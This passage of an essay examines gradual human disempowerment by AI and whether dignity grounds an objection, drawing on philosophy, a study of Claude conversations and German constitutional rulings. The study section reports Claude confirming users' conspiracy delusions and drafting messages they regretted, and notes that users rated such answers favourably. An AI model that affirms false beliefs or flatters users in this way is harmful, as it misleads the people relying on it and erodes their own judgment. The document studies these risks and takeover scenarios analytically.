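Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, doubts that gradual disempowerment would go so smoothly. He thinks that gradual scenarios treat technology as advancing on its own while the public looks on. English textile workers known as the Luddites smashed machinery in 1811 and 1812, farm labourers destroyed threshing machines in the 1830s, and American screenwriters went on strike in 2023 partly to win protection against AI. The people whose jobs AI now threatens are often skilled professionals, who may be better at organising than weavers were. Jedlička also expects countries to diverge, since the European Union, China and the United States regulate AI very differently.

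Jedlička proposes that the largest disruption may come before very advanced AI does, caused by the expectation of it. He calls such a break in social life a "social singularity". If enough depositors believe that a bank will fail, they withdraw their money and it fails. Predictions about AI might instead prevent what they predict, because people who believe that they are about to lose control may act in time to keep it.

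Jedlička overstates his case when he writes that Kulveit and colleagues consider only feedback that makes matters worse. They discuss redistribution and regulation at some length and argue that these remedies can backfire. They also ask why people would not notice the process and stop it, and answer that the companies that gain from it would use their wealth to influence both laws and opinion. A government with automated police would no longer depend on officers' willingness to put down a revolt. The Luddites are also an awkward precedent for Jedlička, since they failed to stop the machines.

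Jedlička is more convincing about differences between countries. A country that kept people in charge and still prospered would give others an example to copy. Kulveit and colleagues fear that such a country would fall behind, so that the most powerful economies would be those where people have the least power, but nobody knows how far behind it would fall. Jedlička concedes that events could follow the gradual scenario for a long time before any revolt interrupted it.

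### What people already hand over to AI

Evidence about individuals is easier to collect than evidence about civilisations. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) examined 1.5 million conversations with Claude from 12 to 19 December 2025. At the time, two of the four authors worked at Anthropic, Claude's developer, and the other two had helped write *Gradual Disempowerment*.

They were looking for situational disempowerment, in which relying on an AI system leaves a person with false beliefs, or with judgments or actions that don't reflect her values. Their example is someone deciding whether to support a building project that would clear a forest. An AI system could falsely tell her that the forest is only scrubland. It could press her into judging that jobs matter more than wildlife, although she doesn't think so. Or it could write her letter to the authorities and misstate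 her position.

Researchers can rarely tell from a transcript what someone truly values, so Sharma and colleagues mostly measured the potential for each kind of distortion. They had another Claude model rate that potential as none, mild, moderate or severe. The model's ratings fell within one step of a human's more than 95 per cent of the time, which is not a very demanding standard on a four-step scale.

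| What the conversation contained | Share of conversations |
|---|---|
| Severe potential to distort beliefs | 0.076 per cent, or about 1 in 1,300 |
| Signs that someone had adopted a distorted belief | 0.048 per cent, or about 1 in 2,100 |
| Signs that someone had acted against their own values | 0.018 per cent, or about 1 in 5,600 |
| Moderate or severe potential of any kind, in conversations about relationships and lifestyle | About 8 per cent |
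| The same, in conversations about software development | Under 1 per cent |

In the worst conversations about beliefs, Claude assured people that spies or relatives were conspiring against them, using words such as "CONFIRMED" and "SMOKING GUN". In other conversations, it wrote romantic messages with emojis and advice on when to send them. Some people sent such messages and immediately regretted it, and a common complaint was "it wasn't me". Severe cases are rare, but a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 a day with severe potential to distort beliefs.

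In a separate sample of more than 500,000 user-rated conversations, those with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment got a thumbs-up more often than average. The same was true of conversations in which users had visibly adopted a false belief, presumably because they did not know it was false. Ratings were much lower when users had let Claude's words or judgments replace their own and showed signs of regret.

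This could matter because companies train models partly on what users prefer. But Sharma and colleagues tested a standard preference model, a program that predicts which answers people will like. Choosing the answers it scored highest did not make disempowering answers much more or less common on questions designed to invite them.

The study is weak evidence about whole societies because it covers one company's chatbot and looks at each conversation separately, without following anyone over time. Among conversations that users rated, the share with moderate or severe disempowerment potential rose between late 2024 and late 2025, but the mix of users who leave ratings may have changed. Sharma and colleagues suggest one link to gradual disempowerment. If people who work with AI outcompete people who work without it, and their work no longer reflects what they value, the economy and culture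 may drift away from human values even while humans still hold the jobs. Their data do not test this hypothesis.

Dignity adds little to the complaint about these conversations. Honesty and autonomy are enough to explain why it is wrong to confirm somebody's delusion.

### A kindly governed society

Suppose that a country's institutions buy AI systems over fifty years, each purchase sensible, until the systems run its ministries, courts, companies and newspapers. Everyone has a large income, excellent doctors and safe streets. The systems never lie, and they patiently explain anything people ask about. People still vote, but nothing depends on the result. When the residents of one port vote nine to one to keep their old harbour, the systems thank them, correctly explain why a new one would be better, and build it. Nobody can overrule or replace the systems, now or in the future.

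The last condition matters because, as Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) point out in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, people who delegate decisions have not permanently lost power if they can still take the decisions back. A country that lets AI run its railways but could hire human managers next year has only delegated control of them. On their definition, the kindly governed society is permanently disempowered, even if its people live well.

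By the standards of *Who's in Charge?*, however, none of the port's residents need be disempowered. They know exactly how the systems treat their votes, judge this by their own values, and act on those values by voting for the old harbour. They lack only the power to get it. Sharma and colleagues accept this implication, saying that people can be fully empowered in the paper's sense in a world that does not suit them.

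The philosopher Bales (2024), in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, offers finer distinctions. He writes about AI systems that actively seize power, and mostly leaves aside how bad the result would be, but his three forms of disempowerment fit the gradual case as well:

- **Incapacitation** is losing the capacity to build a good life, with food, shelter, friends and meaningful things to do.
- **Disenfranchisement** is humanity's loss of influence over the decisions that shape civilisation.
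- **Domination** is being under someone's illegitimate power.

In the kindly governed society, people are not incapacitated, but they are totally disenfranchised. Whether they are also dominated depends on what makes power illegitimate. An honourable basketball coach has power over the players but does not dominate them, because they agreed to it and the coach uses it to help them. Bales thinks that power which benefits people still dominates them if nobody exercises it in order to benefit them, and that this harm has to be weighed against the benefits. He rejects another view he discusses, that power over people never counts as domination if it benefits them.

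This is one way disempowerment could be bad in itself. If Bales is right, the residents may suffer a harm that no measure of their health or income would capture. But enough health and income might outweigh that harm, so on its own it would do poorly on the test of priority.

The republican tradition in political philosophy, which Bales mentions but does not rely on, takes a stricter view. Its best-known modern defender, Philip Pettit, holds that a slave with a gentle master is still unfree, because the master could interfere whenever he liked. By this standard, the residents are unfree even if the systems have never overruled a vote. Luck (2025), in *Freedom, AI and God*, argues that being dominated by a friendly super-AI might not be so bad. The comparison with God in Luck's title raises a fair challenge for religious defenders of dignity, who already believe they live under a power that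 could overrule them at any moment and do not find this degrading.

### Barnett's aristocrats

When Kulveit (2025) announced *Gradual Disempowerment* on an online forum, the AI researcher Matthew Barnett replied that peaceful disempowerment could be good. He gave the example of the British aristocracy, which lost much of its relative power during the industrial revolution, a change hardly anyone regrets. Aristocrats did not necessarily become worse off, because the economy was growing, and most other people, whose interests also mattered, gained. Barnett thinks humans could likewise prosper by trading with AI systems that pursue their own goals. Those systems may deserve moral consideration, and people might come to accept their independence as parents accept that of grown-up children.

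In a comment on *The argument for near-term human disempowerment through AI*, Barnett had earlier complained that the word "disempowerment" is vague, because it could describe a world in which humans receive less than 1 per cent of all income but live very comfortably.

Ian Turner, another forum user, asked what humans would have to trade if machines did almost everything better. Barnett answered that humans could live on their property, as pensioners live on their savings, and that the law would protect them, as it now protects each person from the combined strength of everyone else. Turner objected that chimpanzees could not have passed a law to keep humans out of their forests, and that if AI systems earned better returns on their investments than humans did, they would eventually own nearly everything.

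The aristocrats can also serve as a warning. David Duvenaud, who co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment* and *Who's in Charge?*, told Robert Wiblin in an interview that English aristocrats owned the land and had all the political connections before the industrial revolution, yet mostly missed out on the new wealth. Barnett's pensioners might miss out in the same way.

These replies dispute Barnett's forecast that people would remain well off. In the kindly governed society, people do remain well off, so anyone who still objects to that society needs a moral argument.

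### Does dignity answer Barnett?

The limited-state claim, which holds that the state exists for individuals and not the reverse, gives no grounds for objecting to the kindly governed society, because that society's government works for its residents. The claim leaves open who should run the state, and many kings have said, some sincerely, that they ruled for the good of their subjects. It does give grounds for condemning the kind of state that Kulveit and colleagues fear most, which would pursue its own survival and treat people as an inconvenience.

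A defender of the claim can ask why the systems keep the residents content. If the reason is that contented people cause less trouble, then the state serves the systems' purposes and the residents merely benefit, as a farmer's cows benefit from a warm barn. But if the systems really aim at the residents' good, the claim gives no grounds for objecting. It also applies only to states, so it does not cover the companies and newspapers.

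Germany's Federal Constitutional Court has gone beyond this minimum. In 2009 it reviewed the Treaty of Lisbon, which moved more powers from national parliaments to the European Union, and held that citizens' claim to a free and equal share in public power is rooted in human dignity. The judges approved the treaty but insisted that the elected German parliament keep important tasks. Under their reasoning, the kindly governed society would violate dignity however generous its pensions were. The reasoning also fits gradual disempowerment, because powers had been moving to the European Union one treaty at a time for decades. Still, this is one court's reading of one constitution, and the case concerned power moving between human governments rather than to AI.

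Kant's rule against using people merely as a means is little help, because the systems have no use for the residents. His political writings are more useful. In a 1793 essay, he described a well-meaning government that looks after its subjects as a father looks after young children and decides for them how they ought to be happy. He called this the greatest despotism imaginable.

Barnett could avoid that complaint by changing the case slightly, so that the systems ran only harbours, courts and taxes and left people to pursue happiness in their own way. A Kantian would then have to argue that laws must come from the people who live under them. Kant said that the power to make laws belongs to the united will of the people. But he also thought that a law could be just if the people *could* have agreed to it, and he denied the vote to women and servants. Modern Kantians who want everyone to have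 real political influence have to go further than he did.

Equal standing answers the comparison with aristocrats better. A duke who lost his privileges fell to the same rank as everybody else, and eventually he and his gardener each had one vote. Waldron celebrates this change as the spread of high rank to everyone. The residents of the port fall much further, because their votes no longer count for anything. A fairer comparison would be a revolution that let the dukes keep their money but permanently barred them and their descendants from politics. Anyone who believes in equal standing has a reason to welcome the aristocrats' loss of privilege but object to their exclusion from politics.

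Barnett might reply that the residents are still one another's equals. But the subjects of many colonies were also equals in the sense that none of them had a say in how the empire ruled them, and they had good reason to resent it. A harder objection is that an ordinary voter already changes nothing, since one vote almost never decides an election in a country with fifty million voters. But voters can dismiss a government together, while in the kindly governed society no number of votes would be enough. Its people have therefore lost a power they held jointly, in equal shares.

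Darwall's account leads to a similar verdict for a different reason. The residents can demand the old harbour, and the systems will give them an excellent explanation, but no one in this country can hold the systems accountable.

Gradual disempowerment violates dignity most directly on Nussbaum's account, because her list of capabilities includes taking part effectively in political choices. She also denies that more of one capability can make up for a lack of another, so better hospitals would not make up for a vote that has no influence. Barnett could ask why political influence belongs on the list. Nussbaum's answer is that people need to plan their lives and settle common affairs with others. A sceptic may accept this but think that a choir or a football club meets the need.

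| Account | Verdict on the kindly governed society | What would change the verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Limited-state claim | Acceptable, if the systems really aim at people's good | The systems start to serve some other purpose. |
| Image of God | Probably acceptable, while people live decently and find meaning in their lives | Idleness leaves many of them in despair. |
| Kant | A violation, at least if the systems decide how people should be happy | People make the laws through representatives they elect. |
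| Waldron | A violation | Votes can change what the government does. |
| Darwall | A violation | Somebody has to answer to the residents, who can dismiss them. |
| Nussbaum | A violation | People can take part effectively in political choices. |
| Margalit | Uncertain | The systems treat adults' views as children's chatter, which would make it a violation. |
| Rosen | Acceptable, because the systems are courteous | The systems mock people for voting. |

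The accounts differ on whether having a say is part of what people are owed or only a means to other things. Those who see it as a means will object to gradual disempowerment when welfare falls, or when people have reason to fear that it will. That fear is reasonable if Kulveit and colleagues are right that institutions have stayed decent because they depend on people. But proof that the systems would keep treating people well would defeat this practical objection. Waldron, Darwall and Nussbaum give reasons to object that would still apply.

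### How large a share?

These reasons do not entitle humans to any particular share of the world's power or wealth, so they do not answer part of Barnett's argument. If people controlled their own laws and lived well on 1 per cent of a vastly larger economy, it would be hard to say who had treated them with disrespect.

Bales imagines an extreme version, in which humans keep most of the Earth's resources and run their own affairs while AI systems build a civilisation across the rest of the galaxy. He considers this disenfranchisement, because humans have no say in most of what civilisation does, but leaves open whether it counts as disempowerment. An essay in the newsletter of Forethought, a research organisation, suggests aiming for a similar deal, in which present-day values govern the space around us and distant regions are devoted to producing as much value as possible. Such a deal could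 be acceptable on the accounts that condemn the kindly governed society, because political standing means having a say in the arrangements one lives under, and people on Earth would not live under the arrangements made for distant regions.

The deal becomes harder to judge if AI systems live among people and have moral status. Each human might then have one vote among trillions, and Barnett could fairly say that humans, like the dukes, had become ordinary citizens. Bales thinks that humanity's loss of control might be just in such a society once it existed, but it would not follow that people ought to create one. Barnett's comparison with children shows the same difference, since parents with ten children must share the house fairly among them but were not obliged to have ten.

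## Can dignity limit losses that people accept and nobody intends?

Even if Waldron, Darwall and Nussbaum are right to condemn the kindly governed society, a lawyer would have trouble suing over the process that leads to it. Courts have mostly enforced dignity when an official did something to an unwilling person on a particular day. Gradual disempowerment differs from such cases in four ways:

- **There is no single wrongdoer.** Thousands of ministers, managers and customers each contribute a little, and none of them is trying to take influence away from anyone.
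- **People consent.** Employers choose the software, voters elect the governments that buy it, and customers prefer the cheaper service.
- **No step is large enough to be a violation.** A judge who looked at each purchase separately would find nothing wrong with any of them.
- **Private companies take many of the steps.** Constitutions and human rights treaties mainly bind states.

Some invented numbers show how small steps add up. Suppose that people make all of a country's public decisions today, from parking fines to defence budgets, and that every year software takes over 5 per cent of the decisions people still make. The human share would fall to about 60 per cent after ten years, 36 per cent after twenty and 21 per cent after thirty. The yearly loss would also shrink, from five decisions in every hundred in the first year to about one in the thirtieth. A judge could object in the fourteenth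 year, when the human share first falls below half, but the drop from 51 to 49 per cent is no more of an insult than the drop the year before.

Judges can draw lines on a continuous scale. In *Muršić v Croatia* (2016), the European Court of Human Rights adopted a strong presumption that holding a prisoner in a shared cell with less than three square metres of personal space is degrading treatment. But an inspector can measure a cell, and the prisoner is already living in it. Nobody knows how to measure the share of public decisions that humans make, because the decisions would presumably have to be weighted by importance, with a defence budget counting for more than a parking fine.

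Sue Anne Teo, who has defended dignity as a useful concept for AI, is more pessimistic in *Artificial intelligence and its slow violence to human rights* (2025). The term "slow violence" comes from environmental writing, where it means damage that builds up gradually and out of sight, such as poison seeping into groundwater. Teo thinks AI does this to human rights at three levels. First, people increasingly cannot understand how a system harmed them or hold anyone to account for it. Second, the reasons behind particular rights, such as privacy and freedom of thought, no longer fit current conditions. Third, even broad readings of dignity cannot deal with the new problems. Teo's thesis, *Towards Human Rights 2.0*, calls human rights law "conceptually brittle" because it depends on identifying individual victims, state wrongdoers and breaches of separate rights.

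In a chapter from the *European Yearbook on Human Rights*, Teo (2023) also sees some hope and suggests reinterpreting dignity as human vulnerability. This suits gradual harms, because people can become more vulnerable as they grow dependent, even if nobody attacks them. But everybody is vulnerable to somebody, so a judge would still have to decide how much vulnerability is too much.

Teo's diagnosis fits the slap and the prison cell very well, but it fits some German constitutional law less well, because judges there have already dealt with losses that were gradual, widely shared or private. Those cases concerned the European Union, a far-right party and the climate, so applying them to AI is an inference.

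### What a parliament may not give away

The court reads the right to vote as a right to share in governing, and a vote would be worth very little if the elected parliament had nothing left to decide. Citizens could therefore challenge the Treaty of Lisbon, which gave the European Union more powers.

Besides tying this right to dignity, the judges held that the principle of democracy cannot be weighed against other interests, according to the Federal Constitutional Court's *Act Approving the Treaty of Lisbon compatible with the Basic Law* (2009), a press release. They did not draw up a fixed list of powers that Germany must keep. They required that member states retain enough room to shape economic, cultural and social life, and they named areas in which any transfer needs a narrow reading:

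- criminal law
- the use of force by the police and the army
- basic decisions on taxes and spending
- social policy
- important cultural matters, such as schools, the media and religious communities.

Two of the court's conditions would suit AI well. The first is that Germany may not give the EU the authority to extend its own powers. By analogy, parliament could let an AI system assess taxes but not decide which further matters to take over. The second concerns a treaty provision that allowed European leaders to drop some national vetoes unless a national parliament objected. The judges thought a chance to object was no substitute for approval, so Germany's representative may agree to drop a veto only after the German parliament has passed a law. Many rules on automated decisions also give people only a chance to object.

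The ruling also limits what representatives can consent to on behalf of voters. Parliament had approved the treaty by a large majority, but the judges still examined what it had given away, because voters only lend their representatives power and do not authorise them to give up democracy. They held that Germany could join a European federal state only under a new constitution that openly gave up German sovereignty. On this reasoning, a people may choose to stop governing itself, but its representatives may not let that happen bit by bit. Applied to AI, the same rule would allow people to choose the kindly governed society but not to drift into it.

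The ruling is hard to extend to software for two reasons. The EU is a separate public authority, whereas software that prepares a ministry's decisions takes over no legal power. Parliament could also keep all its formal powers while hardly any of its members understood what they were voting on. But the judges described the tasks that national parliaments must keep as "legally and practically" the precondition of a living democracy, and a claimant could rely on the word "practically".

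The other difficulty is that the court approved the treaty, as it had approved the Maastricht Treaty in 1993. In 2009 it found that the EU did "not yet" resemble a democratic state closely enough to need a state's level of democracy. A court can reach that conclusion about each treaty in turn, and so approve them all. The challenge still had some effect, because the court blocked ratification until parliament had passed a new law giving itself more say over European decisions.

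### A party that wanted to and could not

Germany's Federal Constitutional Court repeated the link between dignity and political participation when the upper house, the Bundesrat, asked it to ban the National Democratic Party (NPD). The party wanted an authoritarian state for an ethnically defined people. The *Judgment of the Second Senate of 17 January 2017* explains that dignity includes recognition as an equal member of the legal community, so a "legally devalued status" is incompatible with it. Democracy requires that all citizens can take part equally in forming the political will, and that those who exercise state power answer to the people.

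The judges cared much less about the form this takes. For example, a party may campaign to replace parliament with referendums, but not to establish a one-party state. A country could therefore use AI extensively in government without violating this principle, as long as voters could still hold somebody responsible for the results.

The judges nevertheless declined to ban the NPD. The constitution allows a ban only if a party "seeks" to undermine or abolish the free democratic order, which the judges took to mean systematic action towards that end. They found that the NPD met this condition, but they also required weighty signs that it might succeed, and found none. It had won 1.3 per cent of the vote in the 2013 federal election and had no seats in the federal parliament or in any state parliament.

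Gradual disempowerment is the reverse of the NPD's case, because it might well happen even though nobody is seeking it. A company that sells scheduling software to town halls has no political programme, and the judges would not let anyone infer one from the general climate it contributes to. The rules on party bans are meant to be hard to meet because a ban silences people, and nobody should loosen them to catch software companies. But this part of constitutional law depends entirely on identifying someone who intends the harm.

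One passage in the judgment comes a little closer. A party can do serious damage by creating an "atmosphere of fear" in a small area if this is likely to undermine free and equal participation over the long term. So the judges accept that a private group can damage democracy without winning an election. But they had intimidation in mind, which doesn't describe the case of a resident who stays away from council meetings because the software will decide anyway.

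### Using up future freedom

The court's climate ruling deals most directly with steps that are each too small to matter. Germany's Climate Change Act of 2019 required emissions to fall by 55 per cent from their 1990 level by 2030, but contained much less detail about later years. Several groups challenged it, including children and residents of German islands, Bangladesh and Nepal.

In its *Order of the First Senate of 24 March 2021*, Germany's Federal Constitutional Court found that a law permitting generous emissions until 2030 already affects people's freedom after 2030. The court reasoned that the world can emit only a finite amount of carbon dioxide if warming is to stay below a given limit, and that Germany has a share of that budget. Nobody can yet remove the gas from the air on a large scale, so every tonne permitted today leaves less for later. Almost everything people do causes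 emissions, so when the budget runs low, the state's constitutional duty to protect the climate will force it to restrict driving, heating and much else. The less time is left, the harsher the restrictions must be. The court gave parliament until the end of 2022 to regulate emission reductions after 2030.

They also rejected three excuses that would be just as tempting in a case about AI:

- **"It affects everybody."** A person can complain about a harm to her own rights even if everyone else in the country suffers the same harm.
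- **"It has not happened yet."** People may sue now if the course of events will be impossible to correct later.
- **"Other countries are worse."** Germany produces just under 2 per cent of the world's emissions, but it cannot point to the other 98 per cent. The world needs cooperation, and a state that shirks gives the others a reason to do the same.

The last of these matters most for gradual disempowerment, which fear of rivals helps to drive.

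By inference, each transfer of decisions to AI might likewise use up some of people's future freedom to govern themselves. Whether it does depends on how hard the transfer is to reverse. A town that automates its building permits can hire officials again next year, whereas no one can reverse carbon dioxide emissions that easily. After thirty years, though, there may be no one left who knows how to assess a building. A claimant would have to prove that kind of loss, while the judges could rely on physics for the effects of carbon dioxide.

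The judges could also rely on a numerical goal that parliament had already committed itself to, the Paris Agreement's goal of keeping warming well below 2°C and preferably to 1.5°C. They held parliament to that goal instead of choosing one themselves. The remaining carbon budget could be estimated, though with uncertainty. No parliament has fixed a minimum of human influence. Until one does, judges who wanted to follow the climate ruling would have to set that minimum themselves before they could enforce it.

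The judges relied on rights to freedom and on Article 20a, which obliges the state to protect the natural foundations of life, rather than on dignity. Some complainants had claimed a "right to a future consistent with human dignity", but the judges left open whether it exists because parliament had not violated it anyway. They did say that a similar right, to a minimum ecological standard of living, might matter if protective measures saved people's lives, health and property but not the other conditions for social, cultural and political life. The kindly governed society fits this description. The passage is about a toxic environment, not government by machines, and the ruling did not depend on it, but the judges were considering a loss that someone could suffer while comfortable.

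They cited their earlier rulings on the right to vote in support of the idea that freedom has to last. In one of these, from 2011, the court held that parliament may not give up so much control over public money that a later parliament can no longer decide its own budget. That is a much closer precedent for AI than a case about a power station, because it concerns current representatives limiting what future ones can decide.

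German lawyers disagree about how sound the climate ruling is. Verfassungsblog's *Intertemporal Freedom in the Historic Climate Protection Ruling* (2023) ranks it with the court's greatest decisions and suggests it as an inspiration for the European Court of Human Rights. Behrendt (2024), in *Intertemporaler Schutz grundrechtlicher Freiheit*, finds weaknesses in the German court's concept of freedom guaranteed over time. Extending that concept to AI means relying on a doctrine that scholars still dispute in climate law.

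### When a company does the harm

German law requires the state to protect people as well as to leave them alone. Without the duty to protect, the constitution would be no use against private companies. In the climate case, the Federal Constitutional Court held that the state must protect life and health against environmental damage "regardless of who or what circumstances are the cause". The duty therefore applies even when a private company causes the pollution.

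These duties let a claimant sue the state for failing to act, even if the harm came from private companies and no single company caused it. SCL's *Human Rights and Technology*, an article for technology lawyers, argues that a state could breach its duty to protect if it fails to regulate technology properly when it knows, or ought to know, that human rights are at risk.

But judges enforce duties to protect only lightly. They find a breach only if the state has done nothing, if its measures are plainly unsuitable or completely inadequate, or if they fall far short of the goal. Germany had ratified the Paris Agreement and passed a climate law, so the complainants lost this part of the case. As in the aircraft case, the judges reasoned that the state may choose how to fulfil a duty to protect. The complainants won only because the law itself permitted emissions that would restrict their freedom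 later. A government with an AI strategy, a regulator and an annual report would probably pass the test for a duty to protect, even if people's influence went on shrinking.

It is also unclear what the duty would protect here. In the climate case it covered life, health and property, and a person can lose all political influence without losing any of these. A lawyer could argue that the state must protect equal participation against erosion by private actors, because the Basic Law obliges the state to protect dignity as well as respect it, and equal participation is anchored in dignity. Each premise comes from the constitution or the court, but neither the Lisbon ruling nor the climate ruling draws this conclusion.

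The argument can be criticized as undemocratic. If voters want cheap automated services and elect a government that provides them, judges who intervene to protect the voters' influence are overruling those voters. The judges in the climate case answered a similar objection by pointing out that elections reward short-term thinking and that future generations have no vote. The same answer works for AI, as long as judges protect people's ability to change their minds later and leave them to decide how much software to buy.

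Foreigners would get less protection. The German judges left open whether their state owes any protection to people in Bangladesh and Nepal, but thought any such duty would be weaker than its duty to people in Germany. A country whose ministries run on imported software would have to rely on its own constitution, which may not cover such losses.

### Can people fail to respect themselves?

The German rulings limit what governments may accept on people's behalf, so they do not cover a man who asks a chatbot how to vote because he finds politics tiresome. He is an adult, nobody is forcing him, and he would not welcome a court's intervention.

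Van der Rijt, Coelho Mollo and Vaassen (2025), in *AI Mimicry and Human Dignity*, offer a reason why his consent may not be the end of the matter. They argue that people owe respect to their own dignity as well as to other people's, and can violate it themselves. Their argument builds on Darwall's account of standing:

1. When two people make demands on each other, each recognises the other's authority, and the recognition goes both ways.
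2. Someone who recognises an authority that cannot recognise hers in return is not treating it as an equal. She is submitting to it.
3. Today's chatbots cannot recognise anybody's authority, because they have no moral attitudes.
4. So a person who treats a chatbot as a moral equal debases herself, even if she enjoys it.

Their example is Incitatus, the horse that the emperor Caligula supposedly wanted to make a consul. A horse in the senate might be funny, but requiring senators to heed its "advice" would humiliate them. Similarly, thanking a toaster is harmless unless somebody insists that people do it.

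They rank four uses of chatbots. Looking up facts and automating chores are mostly innocent, as when someone asks for the weather in Oslo. Asking for a schedule that raises productivity without neglecting friends is more doubtful, because the chatbot then has to judge what counts as neglect. Complaining to a chatbot about a service is worse. Someone who complains may get a refund, but she also wants the provider to admit that it wronged her, and a chatbot's apology is not such an admission. Asking for advice on how to live raises the same problem. Artificial companions are the worst case, because they are meant to be treated as friends or lovers.

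The argument is convincing about the horse but less so about advice. A driver who follows her satnav doesn't accept its authority over her, and someone who asks a chatbot to rearrange her week can treat the answer as a draft. She debases herself only if she has the wrong attitude, and many users don't have it. Van der Rijt and colleagues reply that companies build chatbots to talk like people, and that even savvy users may slip into treating them as people. This psychological claim will be truer of some users than of others. The argument would also fail if AI systems became able to return respect.

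A more serious worry is that it permits paternalism. Suppose a lonely widower talks to an artificial companion every evening and feels better for it. Van der Rijt and colleagues accept that companions may relieve loneliness, but they think the offence remains, because putting one's interests above one's dignity is a typical failure of self-respect. Evidence that the widower benefits therefore could not count against their view. That may be acceptable in moral philosophy, but a legislator who reasoned this way could take his companion away to protect a dignity he does not feel he is losing. France's judges did much the same to Wackenheim when they upheld the bans on dwarf tossing.

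The argument doesn't have to lead there. Kant believed that people have duties to themselves, but he thought the state could enforce only the duties they owe one another. Van der Rijt and colleagues direct their advice at design and deployment. They advise against making chatbots that imitate people and against replacing humans with chatbots where mutual recognition matters. A design rule would still let the widower talk to a less humanlike chatbot, although he might not want to. A ban on replacing humans would be harder to defend if he had nobody else to talk to and knew what he was doing.

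Their observations about pressure are more useful to a lawmaker. Companies hide their telephone numbers and keep callers waiting, so avoiding the chatbot takes more and more time. A customer who gives up on reaching a person after forty minutes has consented only weakly to using the chatbot. The law could require the company to keep a human available without telling anyone how to respect themselves.

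As it stands, the argument does not count against gradual disempowerment. A nation could be curt with its chatbots and still let them run its ministries. But the idea that one-sided recognition is submission would apply to the kindly governed society, whose residents cannot contest the decisions they live under or dismiss the systems that govern them, and it seems to fit them better than a man who says "please" to his phone. The charge of paternalism is also weaker here, because people who vote to give up control for good are deciding for neighbours who voted against it and for children who could not vote. John Stuart Mill, who opposed nearly all paternalism, would not let people sell themselves into slavery, because they would be using their freedom to abolish it.

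### Persuasion instead of prohibition

Even if the law should not stop people from willingly handing things over to AI, others can still try to talk them out of it. In February 2026, the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, set up a nineteen-member Council on AI Ethics. It is modelled on the President's Council on Bioethics, which commissioned the volume of essays on dignity that Pinker attacked. The New Atlantis published the new council's founding document, *Offloading Ourselves* (2026), that summer.

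Its writers think other ethics councils have concentrated on practical matters such as job losses, bias and the balance between speed and safety. They consider these matters vital, but say people need a better answer to the question "Who are we, and who do we hope to become?" before they can decide what to do about AI. They begin with chatbots, and they expect several ways of understanding the matter to emerge rather than one set of right answers.

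Persuasion is a sensible way to approach choices that nobody should forbid. Someone who lets a chatbot write her wedding speech breaks no rule, but a conversation about what such speeches are for might lead her to write it herself. Persuasion also avoids the trouble with dignity as constraint, because anyone who is unconvinced can carry on as before. But it does not remove competitive pressure. A solicitor who decides that drafting her own letters is part of who she hopes to become may still lose her clients to a firm that uses AI to reply within seconds.

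### How a claim might go

Suppose the hypothetical decline has continued in Germany for fifteen years, and people now make about 46 per cent of public decisions. Parliament passes a law transferring more of those decisions to software, and a retired tax inspector asks the Federal Constitutional Court to strike it down.

She would get further than Teo's account of human rights law suggests. She could rely on her right to vote and its link to dignity. If private firms had done much of the damage, she could complain that the state failed to protect her, without having to find a guilty company. A court could not dismiss her case merely because everyone else in Germany had suffered the same loss, and parliament could not defend itself just by saying that it had agreed to every step. So in Germany, at least, the absence of a wrongdoer and the role of private companies are smaller obstacles than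 they seem. In a country whose courts do not connect voting with dignity, she might not get a hearing.

She would probably still lose. The judges would ask whether parliament had enough left to decide, and 46 per cent of decisions, including most of the important ones, could easily seem enough for now. Her chances would be much better if parliament had earlier set a minimum level of human control and then ignored it, or if she could show that the country was losing the ability to take the decisions back. Otherwise, her hardest obstacle is still that each step is so small.

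If she complained instead that her neighbours let chatbots choose their newspapers, holidays and candidates, no ruling discussed here would help her. Her neighbours are exercising, even if badly, the freedom that dignity as empowerment protects.

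## Could AI systems have dignity too?

Kant attributed dignity to every rational being. If an AI system ever qualified, the principle people had used to restrain AI might also restrain them. They could no longer assume that they may own, retrain or switch off the system as they please. For example, a lawyer for the software that replaced the retired tax inspector's colleagues could argue that the ministry treated it as a mere object by making it work without pay and planning to delete it, although a judge today would throw the case out.

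### Reason without a human body

In 2020, the philosopher John-Stewart Gordon examined the Kantian idea of dignity and concluded that AI could have it if it acquired certain properties. He therefore rejected appeals to human dignity as grounds for denying robots any possible moral rights. Rueda and colleagues report that Kęstutis Mosakas built on Gordon's view in a 2024 book, arguing that neither an entity's origin nor its material determines whether it has dignity.

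Kant bases dignity on the capacity for morality, which does not depend on having human parents or a biological body. If a colleague had kept her promises for thirty years and an X-ray then showed that her brain was made of silicon, a Kantian would have no reason to respect her less. Kant himself considered non-human minds when he speculated about the inhabitants of other planets.

It is much harder to say whether any AI system has this capacity. A chatbot's ability to explain why a lying promise is wrong doesn't show that it does, since a textbook can explain this too. Being trained doesn't rule the capacity out, because parents and teachers train children, but a critic can still object that a chatbot only follows the rules its developer trained into it and does not bind itself by the moral law. The important question is whether the system could examine one of those rules and reject it for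 a good reason, and not just because a user kept pushing.

Leo XIV's encyclical denies that AI systems "feel joy or pain". Ford (2026), in *What should AI be to us?*, contrasts this with recent studies suggesting that language models may have "access consciousness", the ability to access a thought and use it, which does not require feeling anything. If dignity is based on reason, that ability may matter more than feelings. But Naaman and Pasquale (2026), in *The Dangerous Politics of AI Consciousness*, argue that no test can settle by itself whether a machine is conscious, because people must still interpret the result. The same is probably true of tests for whether a machine truly acts on moral reasons.

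Carmen Krämer argued in 2020 that robot ethicists should avoid the word "dignity" because it confuses the debate about robots' moral status. For example, "this robot has dignity" could mean that nobody may destroy it, that it deserves a vote, or that it carries itself well. It would be better to ask a legislature a specific question, such as whether a robot's owner may erase its memory. But people who use dignity to limit AI can't follow Krämer's advice entirely, because they have to explain why humans have dignity and machines don't.

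### Bostrom's posthumans

The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2005) defended dignity beyond the human species in his paper *In Defense of Posthuman Dignity*. He was mainly thinking of people who might use technology to live far longer and think far better than anyone does now. He was answering writers, including Leon Kass and the political scientist Francis Fukuyama, who wanted to ban much of that technology. Fukuyama believed that all humans share an essential quality he called "Factor X", and that denying humanity's special status would endanger the equality of its weaker members.

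Bostrom distinguishes dignity as moral status, which includes an inalienable right to basic respect, from dignity as excellence or worthiness, which some people have much more of than others. He thinks posthumans could have both, because dignity depends on what someone is and could become, not on "our pedigree or our causal origin". People who fly and live to eighty might already look posthuman to a hunter-gatherer, and they have not lost their dignity.

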